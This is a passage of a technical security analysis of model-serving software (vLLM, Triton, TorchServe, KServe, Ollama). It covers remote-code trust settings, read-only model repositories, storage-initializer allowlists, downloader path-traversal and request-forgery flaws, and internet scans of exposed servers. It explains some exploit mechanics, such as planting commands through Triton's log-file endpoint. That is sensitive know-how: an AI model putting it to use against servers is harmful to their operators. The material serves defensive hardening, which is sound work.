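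The advisory reports no actual compromise and no bypass of `trust_remote_code`, and OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) rates the flaw as medium, at 6.5. That rating seems fair for changed Whisper weights, which could distort the model's answers but would not normally run code. It seems too low for an operator who had turned on `trust_remote_code` and relied on `--code-revision` to limit the server to Python that somebody had read, because whoever controlled the code repository could have put new code on the server at its next start.

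Two of these flaws affected the Kimi-K2.5 image processor. The call that OSV quotes for CVE-2026-27893 hardcodes `trust_remote_code=True` and specifies no revision. Before 0.18.0, an operator who turned off remote code and pinned a reviewed commit could therefore still run Python from the latest version of the repository. Version 0.18.0 corrected the trust setting, but the revision was still missing until 0.22.0.

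### One setting, many places to apply it

An operator sets `trust_remote_code` or a revision once, but vLLM's developers have to apply it in every piece of code that might load a file. In each case, the setting worked on the main loading path but failed on a secondary one, such as the code that loads a vision component or an extra set of weights. Every new model that vLLM supports can add another secondary path, and the developer who writes it may be thinking mainly about getting the model to work.

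The assertion flaw had a different immediate cause, but the code around it carries the same risk. The function that imports an object by name doesn't check the name, so each caller has to make sure it is safe. According to the advisory, about 20 places in the code call this function.

Other vLLM flaws follow this pattern. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* includes two examples. In the first, the code that handles images and audio for the MiMoV2Omni model downloaded files from user-supplied addresses without the SSRF checks that the developers had added to the main download code after three earlier advisories. In the second, a limit on the length of decoded audio applied to the transcription endpoint but not the chat endpoint.

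A more robust design would put the check in the loading function, which could read the operator's settings and refuse any attempt to override them. A developer who forgot about the settings would then get an error instead of creating a bypass. Revisions are harder to centralise than trust, because a component from another repository needs its own revision identifier. The loader could still refuse to fetch such a component for a pinned model until the operator supplied that identifier.

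Hugging Face's own libraries have had similar flaws. CERT/CC traced the Transformers flaw to a single function that, in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, saved remote code to disk before checking for consent. The library's other loading routes checked first. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. vLLM depends on Transformers for much of its loading, so an operator has to keep both up to date.

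Upgrading to vLLM 0.22.0 fixes all five flaws in the table, but that is no longer enough, because Corgea also lists a newer flaw, CVE-2026-114053, with a score of 8.1. According to its title, a request to the server could set `code_revision` for the component that processes images and other media, which allowed remote code execution. If so, callers could choose the code version instead of the operator, and an attacker might no longer need someone at the company to load a malicious model.

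## What does a read-only model repository prevent?

Reviewing a model helps only if its files stay the same until the server loads them. A read-only model repository stops the server from changing those files, but other people and programs may still be able to change them, because "read-only" describes only that server's access.

### Four ways to make a repository read-only

A bind mount gives a Docker container access to a directory on the host. According to Docker's *Bind mounts*, the container can write to that directory unless the operator adds `ro` or `readonly`. The option applies only to the mount it is set on. In one of Docker's examples, a container mounts the same directory as writable at `/app` and read-only at `/app2`, and a folder created under `/app` also appears under `/app2`.

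Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and operators specify the mounts for each container separately (Kubernetes, *Volumes*). Setting `readOnly: true` for the model server therefore has no effect on a helper container in the same pod, or on other pods that use the same storage. In *Read-Only Persistent Volumes on vSAN File Services*, Hogan (2020) found that the pod's own configuration determines whether a volume is read-only, and he gave one pod write access to a volume that another could only read. It is easy to look for the setting in the wrong place, as Hogan did when he expected the access mode in a storage claim (a request for disk space) to make the volume read-only.

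If Triton reads its models directly from a cloud bucket, the operator can give it credentials without write permission, but it may still have write access. According to NVIDIA's 2023 manual, Amazon S3 credentials in environment variables take priority over those in Amazon's configuration file, so a forgotten key with write permission could override a restricted one. For Azure, the only credential the manual lists is an account key, which gives full access to the storage account.

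The last method is to pack the models in a container image and mount it as an image volume. Kubernetes always mounts image volumes read-only, so the server can't change the models. Kubernetes 1.35 enables image volumes by default, although they are still in beta. If the models are in the server's own image instead, the server can usually change its copy while it runs, but Kubernetes discards the changes when it restarts the container.

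| Method | Who can still change the models |
|---|---|
| Read-only container mount | Users and programs on the host; other containers with a writable mount of the same directory |
| Read-only Kubernetes volume | Other containers and pods with a writable mount; for network storage, other machines too |
| Read-only storage credentials | Anyone with write access to the bucket, from any machine that can reach it |
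| Model image | Anyone who can publish to the image registry or edit the deployment |

If a pod refers to its image by a tag such as `v2`, it may load different models after a restart that recreates the pod, because Kubernetes looks the tag up again and somebody may have moved it to a different image. With the usual download policy, a machine that already has the old image keeps using it, so two pods with identical settings can serve different models. Referring to the image by its digest, a hash of its contents, prevents both problems.

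### Mounts that are only partly read-only

A read-only mount can contain another mount that is still writable, such as a network share. In an example from Kubernetes (2024), the host directory `/mnt` has a writable share at `/mnt/my-nfs-server`. A container that mounts `/mnt` with `readOnly: true` can't write to `/mnt` itself but can still write to the share. Kubernetes 1.30 added an option, `recursiveReadOnly`, that makes the share read-only too.

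By default, Docker tries to make submounts of a read-only bind mount read-only too, but this requires Linux kernel 5.12 or later. On older kernels, it leaves them writable without reporting an error. Setting `bind-recursive=readonly` makes Docker refuse to start the container instead, which is safer for a model repository.

Docker also warns that it ignores `:ro` on bind mounts for services, which are containers that Docker manages as a group across machines. An operator can check a container with `docker inspect`, which shows `"RW": false` for a read-only mount. A better test is to try creating a file in each part of the repository from inside the container, because this also covers submounts.

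### What an intruder can no longer do

An intruder who takes over a Triton server through a flaw like the one Wiz found in the Python backend can add their own code to a `model.py` if the repository is writable. Triton will run that code after every restart, even once the operator has fixed the flaw and replaced the container. Other servers that share the repository will run it too.

If the repository is read-only, an intruder has to find somewhere else to store code that will survive a restart. They can still change the model's answers while they control the process, and they can copy the models and any credentials the server holds. A read-only mount also gives little protection in a privileged container, where an intruder with root access may be able to remount the directory as writable.

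Read-only credentials also limit the damage from a malicious model, which could otherwise use the server's write permission to rewrite every other model in the bucket.

### Triton's log-file flaw

A read-only repository can also limit what attackers do with a flaw that lets them write files, such as CVE-2024-0087 in Triton. NVIDIA's *Logging Extension* describes an endpoint that lets callers change Triton's log settings while the server runs. According to MITRE's *CVE-2024-0087* (2024), callers of versions 22.09 to 24.03 could choose any file as the log, and if the file already existed, Triton appended its log text. An attacker could send a request containing a command, have Triton log it into a script, and then wait for something to run that script.

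*Preauth RCE on NVIDIA Triton Server* suggests three kinds of target: the root account's shell startup file, a system-wide environment file and scripts belonging to users' models. A read-only repository would have protected only the model scripts stored in it. Running Triton under an ordinary account would normally have protected the startup and environment files, but not model scripts that the account could write to, so an operator needed both measures to cover all three.

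There is little evidence that an attacker could have used this flaw to plant a working model. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the shell startup file, and the official entry lists code execution as a possible effect without mentioning models. A shell can skip invalid log text and still run the attacker's command, but Python rejects a whole file if one line is invalid, so log text at the end of a `model.py` would more probably break the model than take it over. That would still be a nuisance, because Triton by default exits if an error occurs during startup. A read-only repository would therefore have given good protection against damage to models from this flaw, and probably some against code execution.

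The researchers' account and the official entry also differ on who could carry out the attack. The researchers called it "preauth", meaning that the attacker doesn't need to log in, while the official severity score of 9.0 is based on an attacker with high privileges. The researchers' description fits a default server better, since Triton requires no secret for the logging endpoint unless the operator sets one. Scoring the attack as requiring no privileges would raise the score to 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation the day after publication.

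NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 24.04* stopped callers from changing the location of log and trace files. The logging manual still lists `log_file` as a setting, which may alarm operators who have already updated.

Triton has had other file-path flaws since. MITRE's *CVE-2026-47487* (2026) describes one in the plugin that connects Triton to MLflow, a tool for managing trained models. A path in the model's name could make the plugin read or change files outside the repository, which a read-only repository doesn't prevent. The flaw affects versions up to 26.02. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists two more path traversals that could lead to code execution, both fixed in version 26.06. It's unclear from the short public descriptions whether an attacker could use these two flaws to write files, and so whether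 a read-only repository would help.

### Changes from outside the server

Anyone who can write to the original bucket can change what a server with read-only access loads, at the latest when it next restarts.

Some organisations give many people this access on purpose. Coffea-Casa, a computing facility for particle physicists, runs a shared Triton server with two GPUs. Each user's session includes credentials for the bucket that holds the model repository, and the facility's guide provides a short script for uploading models to it. This is convenient for research, but the server's safety then depends on every user's session, even if Triton's own credentials are read-only.

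Someone on the network between the bucket and the server may also be able to alter a model in transit. NVIDIA's 2023 manual says Triton uses unencrypted HTTP by default for a local or private S3 service. To encrypt the connection, the operator has to put `https://` before the host name in the repository path.

Load requests can bypass the read-only repository. A caller can point vLLM's adapter endpoint to a writable folder such as `/tmp`, or include model files in a request to a Triton server running in `explicit` mode.

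### Writable caches

vLLM compiles parts of a model for the GPU and caches the results so that later starts are faster. It relies on its cache directories being private and loads their contents without checking their integrity. Some of the cached file formats can run code when loaded. An intruder who can't change the model files may still be able to put code in the cache, and vLLM may run it at the next start.

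The danger is greatest when several servers share a cache. A team might mount its models read-only but put the cache on a shared, writable volume so that new servers don't have to recompile everything. One compromised server could then infect the others through the cache.

By default, most of vLLM's caches are under `~/.cache/vllm`, and the operator can move them with `VLLM_CACHE_ROOT`. This doesn't cover everything. If the operator turns off compile caching, compiled GPU code goes to `~/.triton/cache` instead. (This Triton is a programming language for GPUs, unrelated to the model server.)

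vLLM recommends file permissions that let only the owner of the vLLM process read and write the cache. This keeps out other users of the machine, but an intruder who has taken over vLLM already has the owner's permissions. Giving each server its own cache, and deleting it with the container, prevents the intruder's code from surviving there. The price is a slower start. vLLM also allows for copying a cache between environments if it comes from a trusted build pipeline, which would save most of that time.

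According to NVIDIA, Triton release 24.04 makes an extra local copy in a temporary directory when a model in cloud storage has several versions. Read-only credentials don't protect that copy, but Triton deletes it when the server shuts down.

### Servers that have to write

TorchServe saves every archive it fetches in its model store, so a read-only store conflicts with registering models from a URL. Runtime registration has been off by default since version 0.11.1, so there should be no conflict under the default settings, but the archives TorchServe loads at startup must already be in the store. The store may also hold workflow archives, because it is their default location. An operator who needs to add workflows at runtime can set `workflow_store` to a different folder.

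A read-only model store could help operators who turn registration back on. If TorchServe can't write to the store, registration from any address, including a local one, should fail, and callers should be able to register only archives already in the store. This would have blocked both the ShellTorch download and Kroll's way around the allowlist, because each depended on saving a file there. Nobody seems to have tested a read-only store for this purpose, so operators would need to test it before relying on it.

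vLLM's adapter resolvers differ. The filesystem resolver only reads from its directory, so the operator can mount that directory read-only and let another program add adapters. The Hugging Face resolver has to save what it downloads, as does the Amazon S3 example in vLLM's manual, and these need a writable directory.

The usual solution is to separate the program that downloads files from the one that serves them. In Kubernetes, a helper container can write to a temporary volume that the model server mounts read-only. KServe's storage initializer follows this pattern, and the Kubernetes documentation suggests a similar one for web servers. With this setup, an intruder in the model server can't change the files, but one who controls the helper still can. The helper therefore needs its own limits on what it downloads and who can give it instructions.

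### What NVIDIA's launch command allows

NVIDIA's security guide tells operators to restrict write access to model repositories, but its example launch command leaves the repository writable as far as Docker is concerned. The relevant options are:

`--user triton-server -v ${PWD}/model_repository:/models`

The first option runs Triton under an ordinary account with user ID 1000. The second mounts the repository without `:ro`. This omission goes back at least to NVIDIA's quick-start guide for Triton 2.2.0, which didn't select an ordinary account either.

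Without `:ro`, file permissions on the host determine whether Triton can change its models. Linux compares user IDs, not account names, and many Linux systems give the ID 1000 to the first ordinary user. If that person created the repository, Triton can rewrite the files because it also runs as ID 1000. The protection in NVIDIA's example may therefore depend on who set up the machine.

The table assumes a local disk and Docker's usual setup, in which user IDs are the same inside and outside the container.

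| Repository on the host | Triton as `triton-server` | Triton as root |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by user 1000, who can write to it | Can write | Can write |
| Owned by another user, and only the owner can write | Can't write | Can write |
| Writable by everyone | Can write | Can write |
| Any of these, mounted with `:ro` | Can't write | Can't write |

Removing the owner's write permission is not enough in the first case, because the owner of a file can restore it. Adding `:ro` is simpler and works whoever owns the files:

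`-v ${PWD}/model_repository:/models:ro`

Triton itself doesn't need to write to the repository, but a custom Python model might save files next to its script. Operators should test their models with the read-only mount and move any such files to a separate directory.

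## What does KServe's storage initializer check?

KServe's storage initializer seems to check only that it recognises the format of a model's address and can retrieve the files. KServe lists the initializer's functions, including downloading, authentication and custom certificates, but does not mention a list of trusted sources or any test of the files, such as a checksum or signature. Kubernetes provides most of the protection by controlling who can request a model.

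### From an address to a running server

A user deploys a model by creating an InferenceService, a Kubernetes resource that describes the server KServe should run. The central part can be very short:

```yaml
predictor:
  model:
    modelFormat:
      name: sklearn
    storageUri: s3://team-models/iris/v3
```

KServe adds the storage initializer to the model server's pod as an init container, which Kubernetes runs to completion before it starts the pod's main containers. According to KServe's *Storage Containers*, the initializer receives two arguments, the source address and a destination folder such as `/mnt/models`. It downloads the files, unpacks any zip or tar archive and exits. The model server then starts and loads whatever is in the folder. If the download fails, the server doesn't start.

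A server deployed this way doesn't need a management API to get its model, so the operator can leave runtime loading off. But the initializer runs again for every new pod, so each new pod loads whatever is in the bucket at that point, even if nobody has edited the InferenceService.

KServe handles some addresses without downloading anything. For a `pvc://` address, it mounts an existing Kubernetes volume. For an `oci://` address, the model comes in a container image, which KServe runs beside the server as a "modelcar". An untrusted image could therefore run its own programs in the pod, even if the model inside is a harmless safetensors file.

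The initializer also doesn't affect what the server loads later. If the operator has turned on vLLM's runtime LoRA switch, callers can add adapters that never passed through the initializer. It doesn't fix flaws in the server either. KServe 0.17, announced in March (Sun, 2026, *Announcing KServe v0.17*), came with vLLM 0.15.1, which still ignored `trust_remote_code` for two models. KServe 0.18 moved to vLLM 0.19.0 (Spolti, 2026, *Announcing KServe v0.18*), which fixed the trust setting but lacked the revision and API key fixes in 0.22.0.

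### Who can choose the model?

In KServe, the request to load a model goes to the Kubernetes API, not the model server. This improves on Triton's single shared secret because Kubernetes identifies each caller and can give callers different permissions and record who changed what.

Each InferenceService belongs to a namespace, a division of the cluster that operators often assign to one team. On a plain Kubernetes cluster, only administrators can create InferenceServices by default, because the standard `edit` role doesn't cover resource types defined by an add-on unless the add-on extends the role. Most platforms grant the permission widely because their users need to deploy models. Kubeflow, a machine learning platform that includes KServe, typically gives each user a namespace and lets them create InferenceServices in it. Deployment pipelines often have the permission too, so anyone who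 can merge a change into the repository a pipeline deploys from can choose a model.

The security firm Ada Logics audited Kubeflow in August and September 2025. The threat model in *Kubeflow Security Audit* (Korczynski and Korczynski, 2025) treats ordinary cluster users as untrusted and low-privileged. KServe lets these users specify their own container image in an InferenceService, so a malicious user can run code without a malicious model. A rule about model addresses protects well-meaning users from bad models, but closing this route also requires restricting container images.

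The same user can weaken the server's own controls. Version 0.14 added the option to pass `trust_remote_code` to vLLM, according to a copy of the release announcement on API Evangelist, so one person can choose a model and permit its code to run. KServe's developers have started to limit what users can set. Since version 0.18, KServe rejects any InferenceService that sets `PYTHONPATH`, which tells Python where to look for modules. A user could presumably have set it to make the server import Python files from the downloaded model instead of its own.

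An administrator who wants to review model sources has to look in several places:

| Resource | Field | What it loads |
|---|---|---|
| InferenceService | `storageUri` | One model |
| InferenceService | `storageUris` | Files from several sources |
| LLMInferenceService | `uri`, under `model` | A language model |
| TrainedModel | `storageUri` | A model added to a running server |
| LocalModelCache and LocalModelNamespaceCache | `sourceModelUri` | A copy kept on the cluster's machines |

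An admission policy that checks only `storageUri` would miss most of these. LoRA adapters are easy to overlook because KServe's *Multiple Storage URIs* recommends storing them separately from the base model. In its example, the base model is on Hugging Face and the adapter is in an S3 bucket, so a reviewer who approved only the base model would leave the adapter unreviewed.

A LocalModelCache makes its copy available to the whole cluster, so a bad copy can affect every team that uses it. KServe 0.18 added LocalModelNamespaceCache, which limits a copy to one namespace.

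### A list of formats that looks like an allowlist

A resource called ClusterStorageContainer, introduced in version 0.11, contains a field that an operator could easily mistake for an allowlist. It pairs a downloader image with the address formats that the image supports. KServe's documentation gives these formats for the default initializer:

| Format | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `gs://` | Any Google Cloud Storage bucket |
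| `s3://` | Any S3 bucket |
| `hdfs://`, `webhdfs://` | Any Hadoop file system |
| `https://(.+?).blob.core.windows.net/(.+)` | Azure blob storage |
| `https://(.+?).file.core.windows.net/(.+)` | Azure file shares |
| `https?://(.+)/(.+)` | Any web address with a path |

KServe compares the model's address with these formats to decide which downloader to use. The list refuses almost nothing. Its last pattern accepts any website, much as TorchServe's default `allowed_urls` does, and the `s3://` prefix accepts a stranger's bucket as readily as the operator's own. (This list has no entry for Hugging Face, which KServe now supports, so operators should read the list in their own cluster.)

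Deleting the web pattern and changing `s3://` to `s3://team-models/` might turn the list into an allowlist, but KServe's documentation doesn't guarantee it. The documentation covers what happens when an address matches a format, but not what happens when it matches none. KServe may fall back on a default image, which is built into the code that adds the initializer to a pod, according to pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for Go software. An operator who tries this should deploy a test model from a bucket that is not on the list and check whether KServe refuses it.

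The Azure patterns would also have to change. The `(.+?)` also matches slashes, so the pattern accepts an address on somebody else's website if the path contains Azure's domain:

`https://example.org/a.blob.core.windows.net/model`

This makes no difference while the general web pattern is present, but it matters to an operator who removes that pattern and assumes only Azure is left. Nobody seems to have tested whether the Azure downloader could fetch a model from such an address.

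KServe also lets operators supply a custom initializer, which can make stronger checks. Its container image only has to accept the source address and the destination folder, so its code could compare the address with a real allowlist or verify a signature before the server starts. The custom initializer should replace the default one for the address formats it covers, because KServe doesn't guarantee which ClusterStorageContainer it will use when two support the same address. If a strict initializer is added alongside the default, it might never run.

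Kubeflow's model registry, a catalogue of trained models, uses a custom initializer of this kind. pkg.go.dev's *Model Registry Custom Storage Initializer* describes the initializer as a small Go program that looks up a model's original location in the registry when a user requests an address such as `model-registry://iris/v1`. An organisation can therefore keep approved models in one catalogue, but anyone who can edit the catalogue can redirect the next pod to different files. The registry's address format supplements the default ones, so users can still enter an ordinary web address unless the operator blocks it.

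The storage initializer's code can also change. KServe's example uses the image tag `latest`, so an operator who has reviewed the code should replace the tag with a digest.

### Credentials and the read-only mount

The initializer gets its storage credentials from secrets, which operators usually attach to a service account, the identity a pod runs under. It can read only the private buckets those credentials allow, which limits the private models a user can obtain. This does little to keep out untrusted models, because the initializer needs no credentials to download from a public bucket or web page.

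Someone who can create an InferenceService can normally choose any service account in the same namespace, so teams that share a namespace in effect share their storage credentials. A team with confidential models therefore needs its own namespace.

By default, the model server has read-only access to its model volume. Version 0.14 introduced an annotation, a label-like setting on the resource, that mounts a Kubernetes storage volume with write access instead. The person who deploys the model sets this annotation, so an operator who depends on the read-only mount has to check for the annotation.

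### How KServe loads models into a running server

KServe also has an older way to add models without a restart, using the TrainedModel resource and a program called the agent. The agent is written in Go and runs in the server's pod for as long as the pod exists, whereas the storage initializer is written in Python and exits before the server starts.

A TrainedModel contains the address of a model and the name of the InferenceService that should serve it. When a user creates one, KServe adds the model to a configuration file that the agent watches. The agent then downloads the model's files into a subfolder of the model folder and sends the server a load request from inside the pod. When the user deletes the TrainedModel, the agent sends the server an unload request.

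The model server therefore has to accept load requests, which for Triton means running in `explicit` mode. Anyone else who can reach the server's load endpoint can then load models without any Kubernetes permission on TrainedModels, unless the operator has restricted that endpoint.

The agent also has its own download code. pkg.go.dev's *storage* (2024) documents separate downloaders for S3, Google Cloud Storage and the web, and the only supported prefixes are `s3://`, `gs://`, `https://` and `http://`. KServe validates a TrainedModel when somebody creates or changes it, but a check of the prefix would still admit any bucket or website. Because the agent doesn't use the initializer's container, a signature check in a custom initializer would apparently not cover models loaded through a TrainedModel.

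TrainedModel is still part of KServe. Sun lists it among the resources that the core component manages in version 0.17, and Kubeflow's 26.03.1 release includes KServe 0.18.0. Kubernetes has separate permissions for creating TrainedModels and InferenceServices, so operators who don't use TrainedModels can withhold permission to create them. A pod can have an agent container without using runtime loading, because the agent also handles request logging and batching.

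### What the Ada Logics audit found

Ada Logics' auditors reported two flaws in the download code of KServe's agent, although KServe was not one of the six code repositories they set out to audit. They rated each flaw "moderate", which corresponds to a combined score of 6 or 7 out of 10 for exposure and impact.

The first is a server-side request forgery in the HTTPS downloader. The agent sends a request to any address it receives. The auditors compared it to a flaw they had found in Kubeflow Pipelines, where the code had no list of permitted domains, did not block internal addresses and did not check the destination again after a redirect.

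To exploit the flaw, an attacker must be able to set a model's address. Someone who can already create InferenceServices would gain little, because they can run their own container and send requests from it. The flaw matters more on a platform that lets users add TrainedModels to a server but not run their own containers. The reply goes into the model folder, not back to the attacker, so stealing data this way would probably take further steps, though the request alone might trigger an action on an internal service. The auditors also found that many components in a standard Kubeflow installation had no network policy, the Kubernetes rule that limits which pods can connect to each other, so a forged request could reach more of them than it should.

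The second flaw is a path traversal in the Google Cloud Storage downloader. The agent builds each local file's path by joining the model's folder to the object's name in the bucket. Google permits almost any characters in object names, including "..", so the path can lead outside the folder. If a file already exists at that path, the agent deletes it and writes the downloaded file in its place.

Korczynski and Korczynski demonstrated this with an automated test in which an object from a simulated bucket replaced a file called `passwd` one level above the model's folder. The test confirms that the file in the mock `etc` folder stayed the same, although their description mentions overwriting a mock `etc/passwd`. The result is still serious because, on a server with several models, the other models' folders are one level above.

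An attacker needs write access to a bucket the agent downloads from, and has to wait for a download. Anyone with that access could already supply a malicious model, which the server might run. The flaw also lets them alter models from other buckets, so a team that controls one unimportant model could replace an important one on the same server. After a quick review, the auditors thought the S3 downloader had the same flaw.

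Their report lists both findings as "Reported", meaning that they had told the developers. KServe's list of changes from version 0.16.0 to the first test release of 0.18.0 doesn't mention either one. A change with a vague title, such as "Address several CVEs", could include a fix, but operators should assume that both flaws remain until they have checked the code of their version.

### Which component held the other flaws?

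Version 0.17.0 fixed two flaws that are easy to confuse with the auditors' findings. Aikido's *kserve is vulnerable to Path Traversal* (2026) describes both and rates them "high". In the first, the agent's web downloader used part of the model's address in a file path without checking it, so a crafted address could make the downloader delete files elsewhere. The second is a ZipSlip flaw, like TorchServe's, in the code that unpacked tar archives.

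The first of these was in `https.go`, the same file as the request forgery. The 0.17.0 fix to that file prevents path traversal, and nothing in its title concerns which addresses the agent may contact, so it doesn't show that the auditors' finding was closed.

Aikido, a security company, attributes the flaw in `https.go` to the storage initializer and lists the Python package `kserve` as affected, but the auditors' source code links point to a file in the agent. The archive function, `extractTarFiles`, is probably in the agent too, since its name follows Go style and the Python module would normally use underscores. A team that upgraded only the Python package would pass a scan that relies on Aikido's entry, but the agent's container would still have the vulnerable code.

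Aikido also writes that an attacker could delete arbitrary files "on the host". In a normal deployment, the agent can access only its own container and the volumes mounted in it, so deletions should be limited to those. The volumes include the model folder, which is usually what an attacker would want.

Much less is public about two earlier flaws. Aikido's *github.com/kserve/kserve is vulnerable to Insufficiently Protected Credentials* (2025) reports that versions 0.14.0 to 0.15.2 exposed credentials and that 0.16.0 fixed this. The entry names the Go module, so the flaw is probably not in the Python initializer, but it could be in the agent, the controller or the code that configures new pods. The entry also does not identify the exposed credentials. Operators who ran those versions would be wise to replace their storage keys as well as upgrade.

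Sonatype (2025), another security company, records a different path traversal and scores it 9.3 out of 10. The last affected Go version is 0.14.1, so 0.15.0 presumably contained the fix. Sonatype lists both the Go module and the Python package but does not identify the component in its public summary.

| Flaw | Component | Rating | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request forgery in the HTTPS downloader | Agent | Moderate | None named up to the first test release of 0.18.0 |
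| Path traversal through object names (Google, apparently also S3) | Agent | Moderate | None named up to the first test release of 0.18.0 |
| File deletion through a crafted web address | Agent | High | 0.17.0 |
| Unsafe unpacking of tar archives | Probably the agent | High | 0.17.0 |
| Exposed credentials | Go code, component not public | Medium | 0.16.0 |
| Earlier path traversal | Not public | Critical | Apparently 0.15.0 |

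None of these records clearly identifies a flaw in the Python initializer. That is mildly reassuring for operators who never use TrainedModels, but it may partly reflect where people have looked for flaws. The initializer also unpacks archives from sources that users choose, and version 0.17 added Git repositories as a source.

### ModelMesh

ModelMesh is a separate system for organisations with more models than they can keep in memory. It manages a pool of model servers, routinely loading models on request and removing those that nobody has used for a while. An ordinary prediction request can trigger a load, as with vLLM's resolver plugins, but only for a model that somebody has already registered through Kubernetes.

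Users can register models with an InferenceService or with ModelMesh's own resource, the Predictor. A policy that covers only InferenceServices would miss models registered with a Predictor. ModelMesh also has its own download code, so neither a custom storage initializer nor a fix to KServe's agent automatically protects it.

The integration never became the main way KServe serves models. *ModelMesh Serving*, from an older edition of KServe's manual, described it as in alpha, with some features not yet working. KServe still offered ModelMesh as an optional installation in May 2026, but Red Hat has listed its own ModelMesh platform as deprecated since OpenShift AI 2.19. Teams that still run ModelMesh should find out who will fix future flaws in its download code.

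## How often are these controls off or misconfigured?

Nobody seems to know how often these controls are off or misconfigured. Calculating a rate would require a count of deployments, the value of the setting in each, and whether outsiders can reach the endpoint it protects. No published study appears to supply all three for TorchServe, Triton or vLLM.

Scans of the public internet are a poor way to estimate how often these controls are off. In a hypothetical company with 200 vLLM servers, 20 have runtime LoRA loading turned on. Five of the 200 are reachable from the internet, and four of those five have it turned on. A scan would find a rate of 80%, when the true rate is 10%, and would miss 16 servers that an intruder already inside the company's network could use. Operators who leave a port open are probably careless about other settings too, so scans are likely to overstate the rate while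 missing most of the affected servers.

### What the scans found

Katz and colleagues at Oligo noticed that TorchServe's management API gives a distinctive reply to an empty request. They searched for that reply in Censys, a service that indexes machines on the internet, and found thousands of servers. They then used "a simple IP scanner" and found "tens of thousands" of addresses, some belonging to Fortune 100 companies and national governments. They gave no exact figures and did not explain why the second count was so much larger.

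A match shows that a TorchServe server responds to outside requests, but not how its `allowed_urls` is set, because TorchServe checks that list only when it receives a request to register an archive from a URL. A server with a strict list and one with the default list would give the same reply to an empty request. To tell them apart, a scanner would have to request that each server fetch an archive, which is much more intrusive, and Katz and colleagues report no such test. Most of these servers probably had the default list, since an operator who overlooked an open management port is unlikely to have edited a setting filed under performance tuning, but this is a guess.

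Exploit Intel's *CVE-2023-43654* lists a template for Nuclei, a popular scanning tool. The template finds possible targets by searching for TorchServe's error message "Requested method is not allowed, please refer to API document". That wording is not specific to the management API. If Oligo's search used the same message, some of its matches could have been prediction ports that operators had opened on purpose.

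A more recent study, *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026), covers vLLM but not TorchServe or Triton. It used FOFA, a search engine similar to Censys, to look for 15 kinds of language model software in April 2025. It found 6,077 apparent vLLM services, of which only 19, about 0.3%, responded to API requests sent without credentials.

The search doesn't establish that 99.7% of vLLM servers are locked, because it relied on the word "vLLM" in a page's title, and vLLM provides an API, not a website. Of the matches, 5,775 were on port 443, the standard port for encrypted websites, and only 189 were on port 8000, vLLM's default. A single domain, nellasushi.es, which belongs to no known AI provider, accounted for 173 matches. Many of the matches may therefore be proxies, chat pages or something else. Hou and colleagues checked samples by hand and put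 the average false positive rate at 2.8% across 15 kinds of software, but the rate for vLLM could be much higher.

The published results group endpoints by function, so they don't show how many servers had the LoRA switch on. A scanner could probably find out without loading anything, because the adapter endpoints exist only when the switch is on. Starlette, the framework beneath vLLM, normally answers a read request with error 405 if the path exists but accepts only submissions, and with error 404 if the path doesn't exist. A server with an API key would probably reject the request before checking the path, so a count made this way would cover only servers without a key, which are the ones that matter most. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

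The evidence on Triton is even thinner. *Nvidia Triton Inference Server Global Footprint*, from the security ratings company Bitsight, lists 66 observations, 31 of them in the United States. That is very few for such a widely used server, perhaps because most Triton servers are behind firewalls or because Bitsight's scanner recognises only some of those that aren't. Bitsight breaks the observations down by country, industry and version but not by control mode, so the data doesn't show how many of the 66 would accept a load request.

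### What is known about Ollama

Researchers have much better data on Ollama, a program for running language models locally. Its API has no built-in authentication, and a single port serves both prompts and requests to download, create, copy or delete models. Downloading, called "pulling" in Ollama, is the closest equivalent to a TorchServe load request that includes an address.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, reports 175,108 unique Ollama hosts over 293 days of scanning. This total is cumulative, not the number open at any one time. Of these hosts, 36% appeared in the scans exactly once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

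Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) show the same gap more precisely in *Ollama in the Wild*. They scanned every IPv4 address daily for a year and found Ollama at 152,137 addresses in total, but at an average of 13,254 per day. The median address appeared on five days. Some servers may have changed address during the year and been counted more than once in the total.

A search index can inflate the figure in a similar way. Hou and colleagues' FOFA search returned 155,423 Ollama services on 20 April 2025. Five days later, Xu and colleagues' direct scan found 16,821, its highest count of the year. The studies covered different ports, which explains part of the difference. But when Hou and colleagues contacted the services that FOFA had listed, only 22,503 (14.5%) returned a version number. Oligo's TorchServe count also came partly from a search index, so it may also be inflated.

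Even for Ollama, it is unclear how many servers would let a stranger load a model. Only 312 of the services (0.2%) responded to a request to pull a model. Hou and colleagues suggest that some operators had partly restricted access to their servers. The form of the test request seems at least as likely an explanation, because Ollama has no login that could allow requests for the version number but block requests to pull a model.

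A normal Ollama installation accepts connections only from its own machine. However, the official Docker instructions open the port on every network interface, and tutorials routinely tell readers to do the same so they can connect from another computer. In 2023, TorchServe's shipped configuration file also allowed connections from other machines.

Xu and colleagues also found that after the disclosure of five Ollama flaws, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses with a vulnerable version later upgraded in place. Vulnerable versions became less common mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared with newer software. If operators of other model servers behave the same way, few existing exposed servers will receive a fix for a bypass.

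Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results to vLLM and similar servers, which differ from Ollama in their network settings, authentication and distribution. Ollama also attracts hobbyists with a single graphics card, whereas a company that runs Triton on a cluster more often has a firewall and a dedicated administrator.

### When a feature needs the weaker setting

Operators copy commands from guides and platforms, so one example can weaken many deployments. In some cases the feature could not work otherwise.

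AIBrix, an open-source platform for running vLLM on Kubernetes, adds adapters to servers that are already running, so it needs vLLM's LoRA switch turned on. Its example deployment turns the switch on, makes vLLM listen on every interface and sets no API key. The example's Kubernetes service limits direct access to clients inside the cluster. Outside requests arrive through a gateway, however, and operators should check whether it also forwards the adapter endpoints.

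AIBrix's production advice covers server replicas, health checks and monitoring, but not who may call the load endpoint. AIBrix does explain how to add an API key, but the key would not be enough in the example as written, because it deploys vLLM 0.7.1, which still has the flaw that lets callers skip the key check.

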